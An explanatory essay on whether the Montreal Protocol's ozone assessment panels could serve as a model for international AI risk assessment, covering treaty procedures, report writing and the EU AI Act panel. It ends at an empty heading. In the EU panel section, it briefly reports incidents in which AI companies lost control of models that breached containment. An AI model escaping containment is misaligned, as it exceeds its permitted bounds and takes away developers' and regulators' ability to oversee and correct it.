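# The ozone assessment panels as a model for assessing AI risk

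## The ozone treaty, its expert panels and the case for copying them

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country in the world has ratified it. These countries, known as its parties, meet every year to decide whether to change the limits. Since 1989, panels of experts have advised them on the atmosphere, the harm that ozone loss does and what industry could use in place of the chemicals. The panels' best-known product is the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, a report that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publish about every four years. A few writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that a similar body could advise governments on AI's risks. Most of their colleagues have looked instead to the UN's climate panel, which works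 quite differently.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometers up. According to UNEP's *20 Questions and Answers*, all the ozone in the atmosphere would make a layer only about three millimeters thick if it were brought down to the ground. That small amount absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules, whose atoms then join other oxygen molecules. Natural reactions also destroy ozone constantly, so the amount stays roughly level unless something speeds up the destruction.

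Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) speed up the destruction of ozone. Industrial chemists developed them in 1928 to replace the hazardous gases then used in home refrigerators, and by the 1970s manufacturers were also putting them into air conditioners, foams, solvents and spray cans. CFCs were useful because they react with almost nothing, but for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They build up until air currents carry them into the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine is a catalyst, so it destroys ozone without being used up. The simplest version of this catalytic cycle has two steps.

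Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom strips an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then destroy another ozone molecule. Bromine, which reaches the stratosphere from the halons in fire extinguishers, does the same many times more effectively. *Twenty Questions* (2022), from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, explains that the destruction ends only when the chlorine and bromine sink back into the lower atmosphere and rain and snow wash them out. CFC-12, a common CFC, has a lifetime of more than 100 years, so ozone loss continues for decades after factories stop making CFCs.

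Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this mechanism in 1974, and for about ten years the damage remained a prediction. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology* (1999), the panels' own history of their first decade, records that in 1985 nobody could yet distinguish any loss caused by CFCs from the ozone layer's natural variation. That same year, researchers reported an unexpected, deep loss of ozone over Antarctica, which turned out to recur every spring. Within a few years scientists had traced this "ozone hole" to human-made chlorine and bromine. Clouds in the cold polar stratosphere make the effect of these chemicals much worse.

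### The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

Governments had started to act before that work was done. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework agreement to cooperate on research and observation and to take "appropriate measures". It set no limit on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required a freeze on the main CFCs and halons, followed by a 50% cut.

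These limits were too weak. In UNEP's projections, the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere peaks only if the limits are tightened twice, as the parties did in 1990 and 1992. The parties can tighten the limits in two ways. An adjustment changes the limits on chemicals that the Protocol already controls, and it binds all parties without new ratification. An amendment can add new chemicals, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In *The Ozone Treaties*, Manguiat (2023), writing as deputy head of the treaty's secretariat, counted five amendments and seven adjustments. She listed this "start-and-strengthen approach" and independent science among the reasons for the treaty's success.

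Permitted production of CFCs and halons ended in January 2010, apart from a few very small exemptions. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic. The recovery is uneven, and in 2026 the Antarctic hole grew to 10.5 million square miles, its largest extent in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributed the growth to the weather and judged that the long-term recovery was still on track.

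### The three panels

Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to review their limits at least every four years, using expert panels' findings. The parties endorsed four panels at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. The technology and economics panels merged after 1990, leaving three.

The Scientific Assessment Panel assesses how much ozone there is, which gases are destroying it, where those gases come from, and what would happen under different limits. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet light affects eyes, skin and immune systems, as well as plants, sea life and plastics. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) tells the parties whether a substitute exists for a given use, what it costs, and which uses qualify for an exemption. Many of its experts come from the industries concerned.

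The panels also differ in who writes their reports and how often they advise the parties. The scientific panel has a small standing core of four co-chairs, who assemble a new team of authors for each big report. They drew on about 230 scientists for the 2022 report. Members of the effects panel write their chapters largely themselves and inform the parties of new findings between reports. TEAP publishes every year, and UNEP wrote in 1999 that it had become a "standing advisory group" for whatever technical questions the parties faced.

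The run-up to the 1992 Copenhagen meeting illustrates how the three panels complemented one another. Atmospheric scientists had identified methyl bromide, a fumigant that the Protocol did not yet cover, as a significant destroyer of ozone. Health specialists predicted that a lasting 10% loss of ozone would cause 26% more non-melanoma skin cancer. Technical experts had found enough substitutes to virtually end CFC use between 1995 and 1997. At Copenhagen the parties brought the phase-out dates forward and added methyl bromide to the list of controlled substances.

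WMO prints a chronology of reports and decisions up to 2022. The table below condenses it and adds the 2026 assessment.

| Scientific reports | Main treaty decisions |
|---|---|
| 1981 *The Stratosphere 1981*; 1985 *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* | 1985 Vienna Convention; 1987 Montreal Protocol |
| 1988 Ozone Trends Panel report; 1989 first assessment under the Protocol | 1990 London adjustment and amendment |
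| 1991 assessment; 1992 supplement on methyl bromide | 1992 Copenhagen adjustment and amendment |
| 1994 assessment | 1995 Vienna adjustment; 1997 Montreal adjustment and amendment |
| 1998 assessment | 1999 Beijing adjustment and amendment |
| 2002 and 2006 assessments | 2007 Montreal adjustment |
| 2010 and 2014 assessments | 2016 Kigali Amendment |
| 2018 assessment; 2021 report on unexpected CFC-11 emissions; 2022 and 2026 assessments | – |

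The 2026 assessment is the panel's eleventh. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The parties changed the treaty in the year after a major assessment five times, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1999 and 2007. The timing was deliberate. WMO and UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994) includes an early version of the same chronology, which ends with a "Vienna Amendment" for 1995, in brackets and with a question mark. The scientists knew when the parties would decide, but not that the result would be an adjustment rather than an amendment.

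### The climate panel and the AI reports

Most people who propose an international panel of experts have in mind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. Scientists in working groups on the physical climate, impacts and mitigation assess the published research and write long reports, and governments then approve each report's short Summary for Policymakers line by line. The cycle takes five to seven years, and the IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes a similar process for AI led by NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. But governments get a text that they have already accepted, and the reports have informed both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The ozone scientists and the IPCC have worked together since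 around 1990, when they jointly evaluated how strongly ozone-related gases warm the climate.

AI has two international assessments of its own. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's task as a yearly report on the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England led to the International AI Safety Report, in which experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio assess the risks of general-purpose AI.

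### Who has linked the ozone panels to AI

The clearest link between the ozone panels and AI governance is one sentence in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group, including Bengio, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper sketches four international bodies that AI might need. One is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to establish what science knows about the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. The paper names the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES) and the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel as "possible models" for the commission. It then takes particular features from the first two and does not return to the third.

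The difficulties they foresaw for a commission still bear on the choice. They worried that there is too little research on advanced AI to summarize, so a commission might have to stimulate the science as well as assess it, by holding workshops, publishing research agendas and writing a common conceptual framework. They also worried about politics, and wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers who act for their states' interests. They pointed out that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no mature discipline like climate science to hold those interests in check. Broad representation would make a commission more legitimate but might make it harder for members to agree. They were unsure whether a commission could build consensus at all, and suggested that the pace of AI might call for "less institutionalized and politically authoritative"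 advisory panels.

The ozone panel fits only half of that description. It has the buffer, because scientists, not governments, settle its text. But it is thoroughly institutionalized, and much of its appeal comes from the treaty article that backs it.

Later work on AI assessment rarely discusses the ozone panels. The fullest comparison of models, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), considers the IPCC, IPBES and the UN's committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). It recommends an IPCC-like process at the UN and a separate, scientist-led report on advanced AI. Velasco and colleagues mention ozone only in passing. Hughes (2025), in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, describes how the IPCC has become an important model for new assessment bodies in fields from biodiversity to chemicals, and notes calls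 for an equivalent on digital technology.

Writers on AI do cite the Montreal Protocol, but for other reasons. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to concentrate the most advanced AI research in a single international body, cites it as a precedent for phasing out a dangerous technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats it as a lesson in cooperation, attributing the treaty's success to clear science, existing alternatives to the chemicals, and the money and technology that poorer countries received. Neither paper discusses the panels. Hardly anyone has written the detailed case for the ozone model, so anyone who wants to judge it has to assemble it first.

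### The case at its strongest

The case for copying the ozone panels begins with complaints about the IPCC. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records the views of participants in a workshop on AI risk modeling, who liked the idea of an IPCC-style body that would draw independent risk models together. They also thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and they expected AI developers to apply similar pressure. Such pressure is harder to apply when governments do not approve an assessment's wording.

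The ozone process is also quicker. Its scientists report every four years, but they can answer a narrow question much sooner. UNEP's *Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP)* page lists reports on emissions of the gas HFC-23 from September 2024 and September 2025, each responding to a decision the parties had made at their previous yearly meeting. The parties must review their limits in light of the panel's reports, and they can tighten many of those limits by adjustment, without waiting for any parliament to approve the change. The ozone treaty also began while most of the harm still lay in the future. Ho and colleagues had this kind of situation in mind when they wrote that some AI risks may need international action before they materialize.

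### What would test it

Speed is the weakest part of this case. The ozone panels' four-year assessment cycle is shorter than the IPCC's but much longer than the yearly cycle of existing AI reports. Velasco and colleagues observe that AI capabilities can shift fundamentally within months, so the panels' short answers to single questions may be more worth copying than their full assessments.

The link between the panels' reports and treaty decisions is the strongest part of the model. It is also the hardest to reproduce, because there is no AI treaty whose limits a panel could help to review. This need not rule out the model, since the ozone reports of 1981 and 1985 came before any treaty limited CFCs, and today's AI reports may be at a similar stage. If so, AI assessments can copy only the early ozone reports for now, and governments would later have to commit to considering the AI reports.

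Pouget and colleagues doubted that governments would trust a UN text they had not approved. Of their three models, UNSCEAR is the closest to the ozone panel, because governments review its drafts but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, partly because radiation science is fairly stable and AI is tied to economic and security interests. The ozone panel is a useful test of that argument because it dealt with a profitable industry and with science that was still changing.

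The ozone panels had a quantity to measure, which an AI panel may lack altogether. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air and measure how much chlorine and bromine it holds. The 1994 assessment forecast that the total in the lower atmosphere would soon peak, and the 1998 assessment reported that it had peaked in about 1994. No single number tracks the risks of AI in this way, and companies hold much of the data that might go into one. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has long relied on industry experts, and an AI panel could do the same, provided that they can be frank about their employers' products.

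Finally, the panels' reports did not necessarily cause the decisions that came after them. UNEP itself noted that in the early 1990s many multinational companies were giving up ozone-depleting chemicals much faster than the Protocol required. If the treaty succeeded mainly because good substitutes became available, modeling an AI body on the panels would do little to reproduce that success.

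## How the treaty puts questions to the panels

*Article 6* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that serves the treaty), sets out the panels' mandate in three sentences. The parties must review the treaty's limits at least every four years, beginning in 1990. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of experts and decide on the panels' membership and terms of reference (the questions they are to answer). The panels then have a year to report their conclusions.

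Most of these duties fall on governments. They must hold the review on schedule and base it on the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, but they do not have to change anything afterwards. Under Article 2, which deals with the limits, the parties "may decide" to tighten them. A panel's report therefore cannot force a decision, but it reaches the governments that can make one, at a time when they must consider the question.

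### The first review

UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) explained to governments that the first review was planned backwards from the parties' London meeting in June 1990. The parties could adopt changes in London only if the secretariat had sent out the proposals six months earlier, by the end of December 1989. Translation took time, so a working group of governments had to settle the proposals in Nairobi in August and September 1989. The panels, set up in October 1988, had finished their work by July 1989.

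The terms of reference that the parties adopted in May 1989, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, required the atmospheric scientists to write four chapters: an introduction, polar ozone, global trends and model predictions. Each chapter was to be 50 to 100 pages long, and the report needed a ten-page summary that policymakers could understand and use. The scientists were to work to a timetable "dictated by the needs of the Parties". Governments kept for themselves the job of preparing recommendations.

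In Nairobi those governments considered five options, ranging from leaving the Protocol unchanged to phasing out CFCs, halons and two more chlorine compounds and restricting the substitutes. The technical panel saw no technical obstacle to the three mildest options. The economic panel thought cost need not rule out any of the five if there was a way to pay for substitutes and technology in poorer countries. UNEP's head then recommended a 95% phase-out by 2000 and a complete one by 2005, and warned that each year of delay might add a decade to the ozone layer's recovery.

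He also pointed out that "at least every four years" permits shorter intervals, and suggested that the panels could meet every two years if the science kept moving so fast. The next two assessments did come sooner, in 1991 and 1994, and the four-year schedule began only after that. Anyone who wanted more frequent assessments for AI could therefore keep Article 6 almost word for word.

### Adjustments and amendments

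Once the panels have reported, the parties can change the treaty by adjustment or amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* allows them to adjust the limits and two scientific figures in the annexes, each chemical's ozone-depleting potential and its global warming potential. In every case the parties are to decide "based on the assessments made pursuant to Article 6", so the panels' work is a legal step in the procedure.

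The secretariat must send out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to agree by consensus. If they fail, they can vote, and the adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting. Those in favor must include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special terms under Article 5 and a majority of all the other countries, so neither group can impose an adjustment on the other. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them.

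Amendments take effect more slowly than adjustments. Under the Vienna Convention's rules (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 9*), a two-thirds vote is enough to adopt an amendment, but unless the Protocol provides otherwise, it takes effect only when two-thirds of the parties have ratified it. The parties sometimes adopt adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting, as they did in Montreal in September 1997, according to the United Nations.

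Methyl bromide, a fumigant added to the treaty in 1992, shows how a question to the panels can lead to a changed number. At the same 1992 meeting, the parties asked the panels for new reports by November 1994, with "enhanced emphasis on methyl bromide", in time for their seventh meeting (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision IV/13*). At that meeting, in Vienna in December 1995, the parties lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6 (reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). This figure is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of methyl bromide destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. It matters legally because countries multiply their tonnage by it when they calculate how much they have produced and consumed.

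The whole sequence took three years. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* records that the changes made in Vienna to the rules for CFCs, halons and several other groups of chemicals came into force for all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months after the meeting.

### The questions for 2026

The parties set the questions for the 2026 assessments at their 2023 meeting, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/3*. All three panels must deliver their reports by 31 December 2026 so that the parties can consider them in 2027. The Scientific Assessment Panel's list has ten items and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's has eleven.

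Some of the scientists' items are broad, such as the state of the ozone layer and its future, but most are much narrower. The parties want to know how much warming the Protocol has avoided, in emissions and in degrees. They want the panel to compare emissions inferred from measurements of the air with emissions added up from reports, to find unknown sources and explain the gaps. If the panel describes scenarios for further action, it must give each one's benefit in total ozone and in a combined measure of stratospheric chlorine and bromine. It must also look for new substances of concern. The decision names several, including nitrous oxide and the solvent dichloromethane. Another item covers proposals to cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, along with the possible effects on ozone of rockets, satellites, supersonic aircraft, wildfires and volcanoes.

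TEAP's list is even more practical. One item is whether factories that make hydrofluoroolefins, a newer family of refrigerants, are leaking HFCs. That question could in principle be answered yes or no. Others concern which industrial processes no longer need controlled chemicals, and how to stop refrigerants leaking from equipment at the end of its life.

Most of these items name a substance, a quantity or a comparison, so a government can tell whether the panel has answered. The parties were already asking questions this way in the early 1990s. The Ozone Secretariat records that they told the scientists to estimate how high-altitude aircraft, heavy rockets and space shuttles affected ozone. In November 2026 they made their latest single request between the big reports, for more analysis of HFC-23 emissions.

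Governments write the questions, so they may leave out the awkward ones. They also have some influence over the people who answer, because they endorse the panels' co-chairs. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/21*, for example, they gave Paul Barnes of the United States four more years as a co-chair of the effects panel. Two provisions limit this danger. The scientists' list for 2026 ends with "any other issues relevant" to the two ozone treaties, and since 1992 the parties have encouraged the panels to report any significant development that the panels think deserves notice. The panels can therefore raise a subject that nobody asked about, although the parties don't have to act on it.

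### The UN's AI panel and the Global Dialogue

No group of states has a comparable relationship with the UN AI Panel. The UN General Assembly established the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add briefs on particular themes as they see fit. The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's work.

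That is nearly all the guidance the panel gets on what to study. The resolution lists no questions and leaves the choice of themes to the experts. Governments therefore cannot easily keep a subject off the agenda, except for military uses, and the panel can turn to a new risk without waiting for a decision. But governments have not told the panel what they need to know or what they would do with the answer. A report on all the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI can be accurate and still be of little use to an official who has to set a particular rule.

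The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that the same resolution created. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet there to discuss cooperation and share good practice on seven broad subjects, from safe and trustworthy systems to human rights and open-source software. The Dialogue has no rules to adjust and no procedure for adopting any. The two co-chairs write a summary, which is the meeting's formal product.

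The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel presented its first report there, and Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities. The second Dialogue will be in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both the panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

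The review would be a natural time to put questions to the panel. The Assembly could take a few of the agreed priorities, turn them into questions as specific as the ozone parties' and set a date for debating the answers. It could do this without a treaty. But it can only recommend rules for AI companies to its member states, not impose them, so it would need a treaty, or something like it, to turn the answers into binding rules as the ozone parties do through adjustments.

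### The European Union's scientific panel

The closest thing to the ozone arrangement is the scientific panel of independent experts created by the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

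artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) describes the panel's two formal powers. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties. It can also ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a company if a third of the panel's members support this. The AI Office may refuse the panel's request.

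An alert carries weight because the Commission can act on it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The ozone panels have never reported directly to an enforcer. They report to governments, which set limits for countries, and each country then regulates its own companies.

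After a special meeting in October, the AI Act scientific panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the two companies had to account for every case in which a model breached containment and describe how they had since changed their safety practices. The EU's experts therefore help a regulator question companies as well as answering the regulator's own questions, which could be valuable in a field where companies hold so much of the evidence. At its November meeting, the panel also discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the AI Office told members which of its priorities needed scientific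 input.

The panel is regional, though. At least 80% of its members must come from countries in the EU, the European Free Trade Association or the European Economic Area. Governments elsewhere have no say in its questions and don't have to consider its answers.

### A number that could be adjusted: the compute threshold

The AI Act's threshold for training compute can be compared directly with methyl bromide's 0.7. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so counts as a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total is a rough measure of the computing power used to train a model. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The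 Act's preamble describes training compute as only one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do.

The Commission can change the figure by itself through a "delegated act", a kind of secondary law. It is supposed to do so when technical progress, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, has made the figure outdated. Under Article 97 of the Act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new figure applies across the EU without a vote in any national parliament.

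The scientific panel has no formal part in this procedure. It may give its opinion, because its tasks include advising on which models pose a systemic risk. But it cannot require the Commission to consider a new threshold, and the Commission does not have to wait for its advice. Its alerts concern particular models and are useful mainly when the threshold misses one, since the Commission can then place a model trained with less compute in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities are equivalent.

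| | Ozone adjustment | Change to the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific basis | A panel assessment under Article 6 | The Commission's judgment of technical progress; the panel may advise |
| Who decides | The parties, by consensus or a double-majority vote | The European Commission |
| Who can block it | A large enough group of parties | The European Parliament or the Council |
| Deadline for review | At least every four years | None in Article 51 |
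| Whom it binds | Every party | Companies that offer models in the EU |

On paper, the EU's procedure is the more agile of the two, because a single institution can start it at any time and the whole process could be over within a year. Yet the threshold has not changed. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was widely seen as outdated. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission also had scientific advice available. Its research service had already gathered outside experts, and one of their six reports dealt with training-compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025).

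An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The EU amended the Act later in 2026, and the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu still sets the threshold at 10^25.

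There may be good reasons for the delay. Companies want rules they can plan around, and a higher threshold would free some capable models from the strictest duties. The compute threshold also differs from methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential, which is an estimate of a physical property that better science can correct. The threshold is a choice about where to draw a line, with compute as a stand-in for the capabilities regulators care about. Scientists can report that models below the line have become as capable as those once above it, but how many models should face the strictest supervision is partly a political question.

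Even so, the comparison counts against the idea that an AI panel mainly needs a powerful regulator to advise. The Commission had the power to change the threshold, had received expert advice on the subject and was under pressure from member states, but it was still free to postpone a decision. The ozone parties may also decline to change a number, but they must hold a review first.

### Whether a panel needs a treaty

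A natural objection to copying the ozone panels is that, without a treaty, no one asks for a panel's reports in order to make a decision, and no one has to respond to them, even if they are excellent. This objection can be made against both the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report.

The ozone reports of 1981 and 1985 came before the treaty's limits, and governments did take notice of the early research. In the preamble to the Vienna Convention, they describe themselves as "mindful" of the studies under way in national and international organizations. They single out UNEP's World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, a research program that predated the convention.

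This reply is right about the earliest stage, when the main task is to establish whether there is a problem and how serious it might be. Scientists can do that without a treaty mandate, and an AI panel can do it now. But it would be a mistake to expect such reports to work as the later ozone assessments did. In 1989 governments had existing limits, five options for changing them and a deadline. Earlier scientists could model the effects of different emissions, but no government needed their results by a certain date or had to decide anything based on them.

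The EU's panel already receives questions without a treaty, though the objection also assumes that only a treaty can supply them. A wider forum may eventually exist too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact on AI, and that campaigners want it to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Both ideas are at an early stage. The EU could test the ozone mechanism much sooner by amending Article 51 to require the Commission to review the compute threshold every year, after the scientific panel has reported on it.

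## How an ozone assessment is written and signed off

After receiving the parties' questions, the scientists choose authors, write several drafts, put the drafts through two rounds of review and spend a week in Geneva agreeing on a summary. Governments have some influence at the start but very little after that.

### Who does what

Four co-chairs run the Scientific Assessment Panel. According to WMO, the co-chairs for 2026 are Lucy Carpenter of the University of York, David Fahey of NOAA, Kenneth Jucks of NASA and Bonfils Safari of the University of Rwanda. The parties endorse the co-chairs, who then form a steering committee with a few other scientists. The committee for the 2022 assessment had nine members, including Carpenter and Jucks, who were not yet co-chairs.

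The steering committee helps draft the outline and suggests authors and reviewers. Governments can propose experts from their own countries for the co-chairs to consider. For the 2022 assessment, the organizers also wrote to many scientists and policymakers to ask for comments on the outline and suggestions for authors.

Lead authors are responsible for a chapter and write it with a small team. In 2026, two lead authors and nine co-authors are writing the chapter on policy scenarios, and two lead authors and five co-authors are writing the chapter on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight (NOAA lists them by name). Many other researchers contribute information. Each chapter also has review editors, usually two, who check that the authors have dealt properly with every reviewer comment.

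People move between these jobs from one assessment to the next. Amy Butler and Amanda Maycock were review editors of the 2022 chapter on ozone and climate, and both are lead authors in 2026. Hella Garny, a lead author of that chapter in 2022, is now one of its review editors. Paul Newman, a co-chair in 2022, is also a review editor. Most teams therefore include someone who has done the work before, and a new AI panel would lack that experience. The rotation also means that a fairly small circle of colleagues take turns reviewing one another's work.

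### From discussion paper to final draft

NOAA publishes the timetable for the 2026 assessment, which the table below condenses.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Scientists comment on a discussion paper; lead authors and review editors are in place |
| January–February 2025 | Chapter teams form |
| April 2025 | Teams submit rough first versions; lead authors and steering committee meet in York |
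| 31 July 2025 | Preliminary first drafts due; the steering committee then reviews them |
| Mid-September to mid-October 2025 | First external review |
| November–December 2025 | Authors and review editors work through the comments |
| 31 January 2026 | Second drafts due; the steering committee then reviews them |
| Late March 2026 | The assessment team meets to finalize the report and draft the summary's main messages |
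| Late April 2026 | Second external review |
| 1 June 2026 | Last day for journals to accept papers that the report cites |
| 30 June 2026 | Final draft of the chapters due |
| 20–24 July 2026 | Meeting in Geneva on the Executive Summary |
| September 2026 | Executive Summary goes to the Ozone Secretariat |
| 31 December 2026 | Full report goes to the Ozone Secretariat |

The three panels coordinate early. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel put the York meeting on its own schedule and planned to share drafts with the other two panels that summer. By then the scientific panel's authors were turning their rough versions into full drafts. The steering committee had three weeks to read these before outsiders saw them.

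External review takes the most work of any stage. In the 2022 round, more than 100 experts reviewed the first drafts and sent over 3,500 comments, or about 500 for each of the seven chapters. In the 2026 round, the authors had about three and a half months after the first review ended to finish their second drafts, and outside experts could then raise further objections.

The assessment can cite only papers that a journal has accepted by the June deadline. Authors can draft a passage around a paper that is still under review, as long as it is accepted by then. As a result, the report is already several months behind the research when it appears. A rule like this would be harder to apply to AI, because much of the important work comes out as preprints or company reports, and some of it never reaches a journal.

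### The last word

The steering committee drafts the Executive Summary, and participants at the Geneva meeting finalize it. WMO hosted the 2026 meeting, according to its *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*. By WMO's account, 74 people attended the previous meeting, in July 2022: the steering committee, the lead authors, the review editors, some co-authors picked by the lead authors, some reviewers picked by the review editors, and a few leading experts invited by the steering committee. Over five days they revised the summary, approved it line by line, and drafted the highlights that appear at the front.

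Unlike at the IPCC, the scientists who wrote and reviewed the report approve its wording. *Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, a 2000 profile from UN Earthwatch, says the finished reports go through the secretariat to a working group of the parties, which cannot change them. Governments can still ask for more work.

The same profile quotes the secretariat's view that no meeting of the parties had ever disputed the panels' scientific or technical consensus. The secretariat was describing a system it helps to run, and the remark is now 26 years old. Still, if governments did accept the panels' findings for a decade without approving the text, that is evidence that they can trust an assessment they haven't approved.

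Delegations take no part in the process, but some people who work for governments or industry do. Two of the co-chairs are US federal employees, and an official from the US Environmental Protection Agency's ozone division co-wrote the 2022 chapter on HFCs. Someone from the air-conditioning industry's trade association, who also served on TEAP, co-wrote the chapter on policy scenarios. They took part as experts, not as representatives, and outside reviewers read what they wrote.

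The steering committee's influence is a greater concern. Its members suggest the authors and reviewers, comment on each draft, write the first version of the summary and invite extra people to the final meeting. If they shared a blind spot, they might well choose reviewers who had it too. Atmospheric scientists can accept this risk because they broadly agree on who the experts are, and because new measurements tend to expose mistakes. AI researchers disagree about whether the most extreme risks are real, so whoever picked the steering committee could largely determine the conclusions. An AI panel that copied this arrangement would need to choose its steering committee far more carefully, for instance by reserving places for scientists known to disagree.

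### How many people it takes

About 230 scientists from 30 countries worked on the 2022 assessment, but only 58 of them wrote the seven main chapters, 14 as lead authors and 44 as co-authors. The others mostly contributed material or reviewed drafts. The group of 58 is not much larger than the UN AI Panel, which has 40 members.

The assessments used to be bigger. UN Earthwatch counted 305 scientists from 35 countries for the 1998 report, which ran to 732 pages. WMO counts 304 scientists and lists 12 chapters. The 2022 assessment involved about a quarter fewer people and had five fewer chapters. The Executive Summary is long, at 56 pages in 2022 and 55 in 2026.

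Chapter leadership has been much less international than the overall count suggests. All 14 lead authors of the main chapters in 2022 worked in rich countries: four each in the United States and Britain, three in Germany, and one each in Australia, Canada and Switzerland. In 2000 the secretariat saw this kind of imbalance as a sign of trust, because the parties "wanted only experts and not mere geographical representation". But the parties' instructions for 2022 asked the panels to involve scientists from developing countries closely and to promote gender and regional balance. The lead authors for 2026 include at least two from China, Bo Yao and Pengfei Yu.

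### The dependence on US agencies

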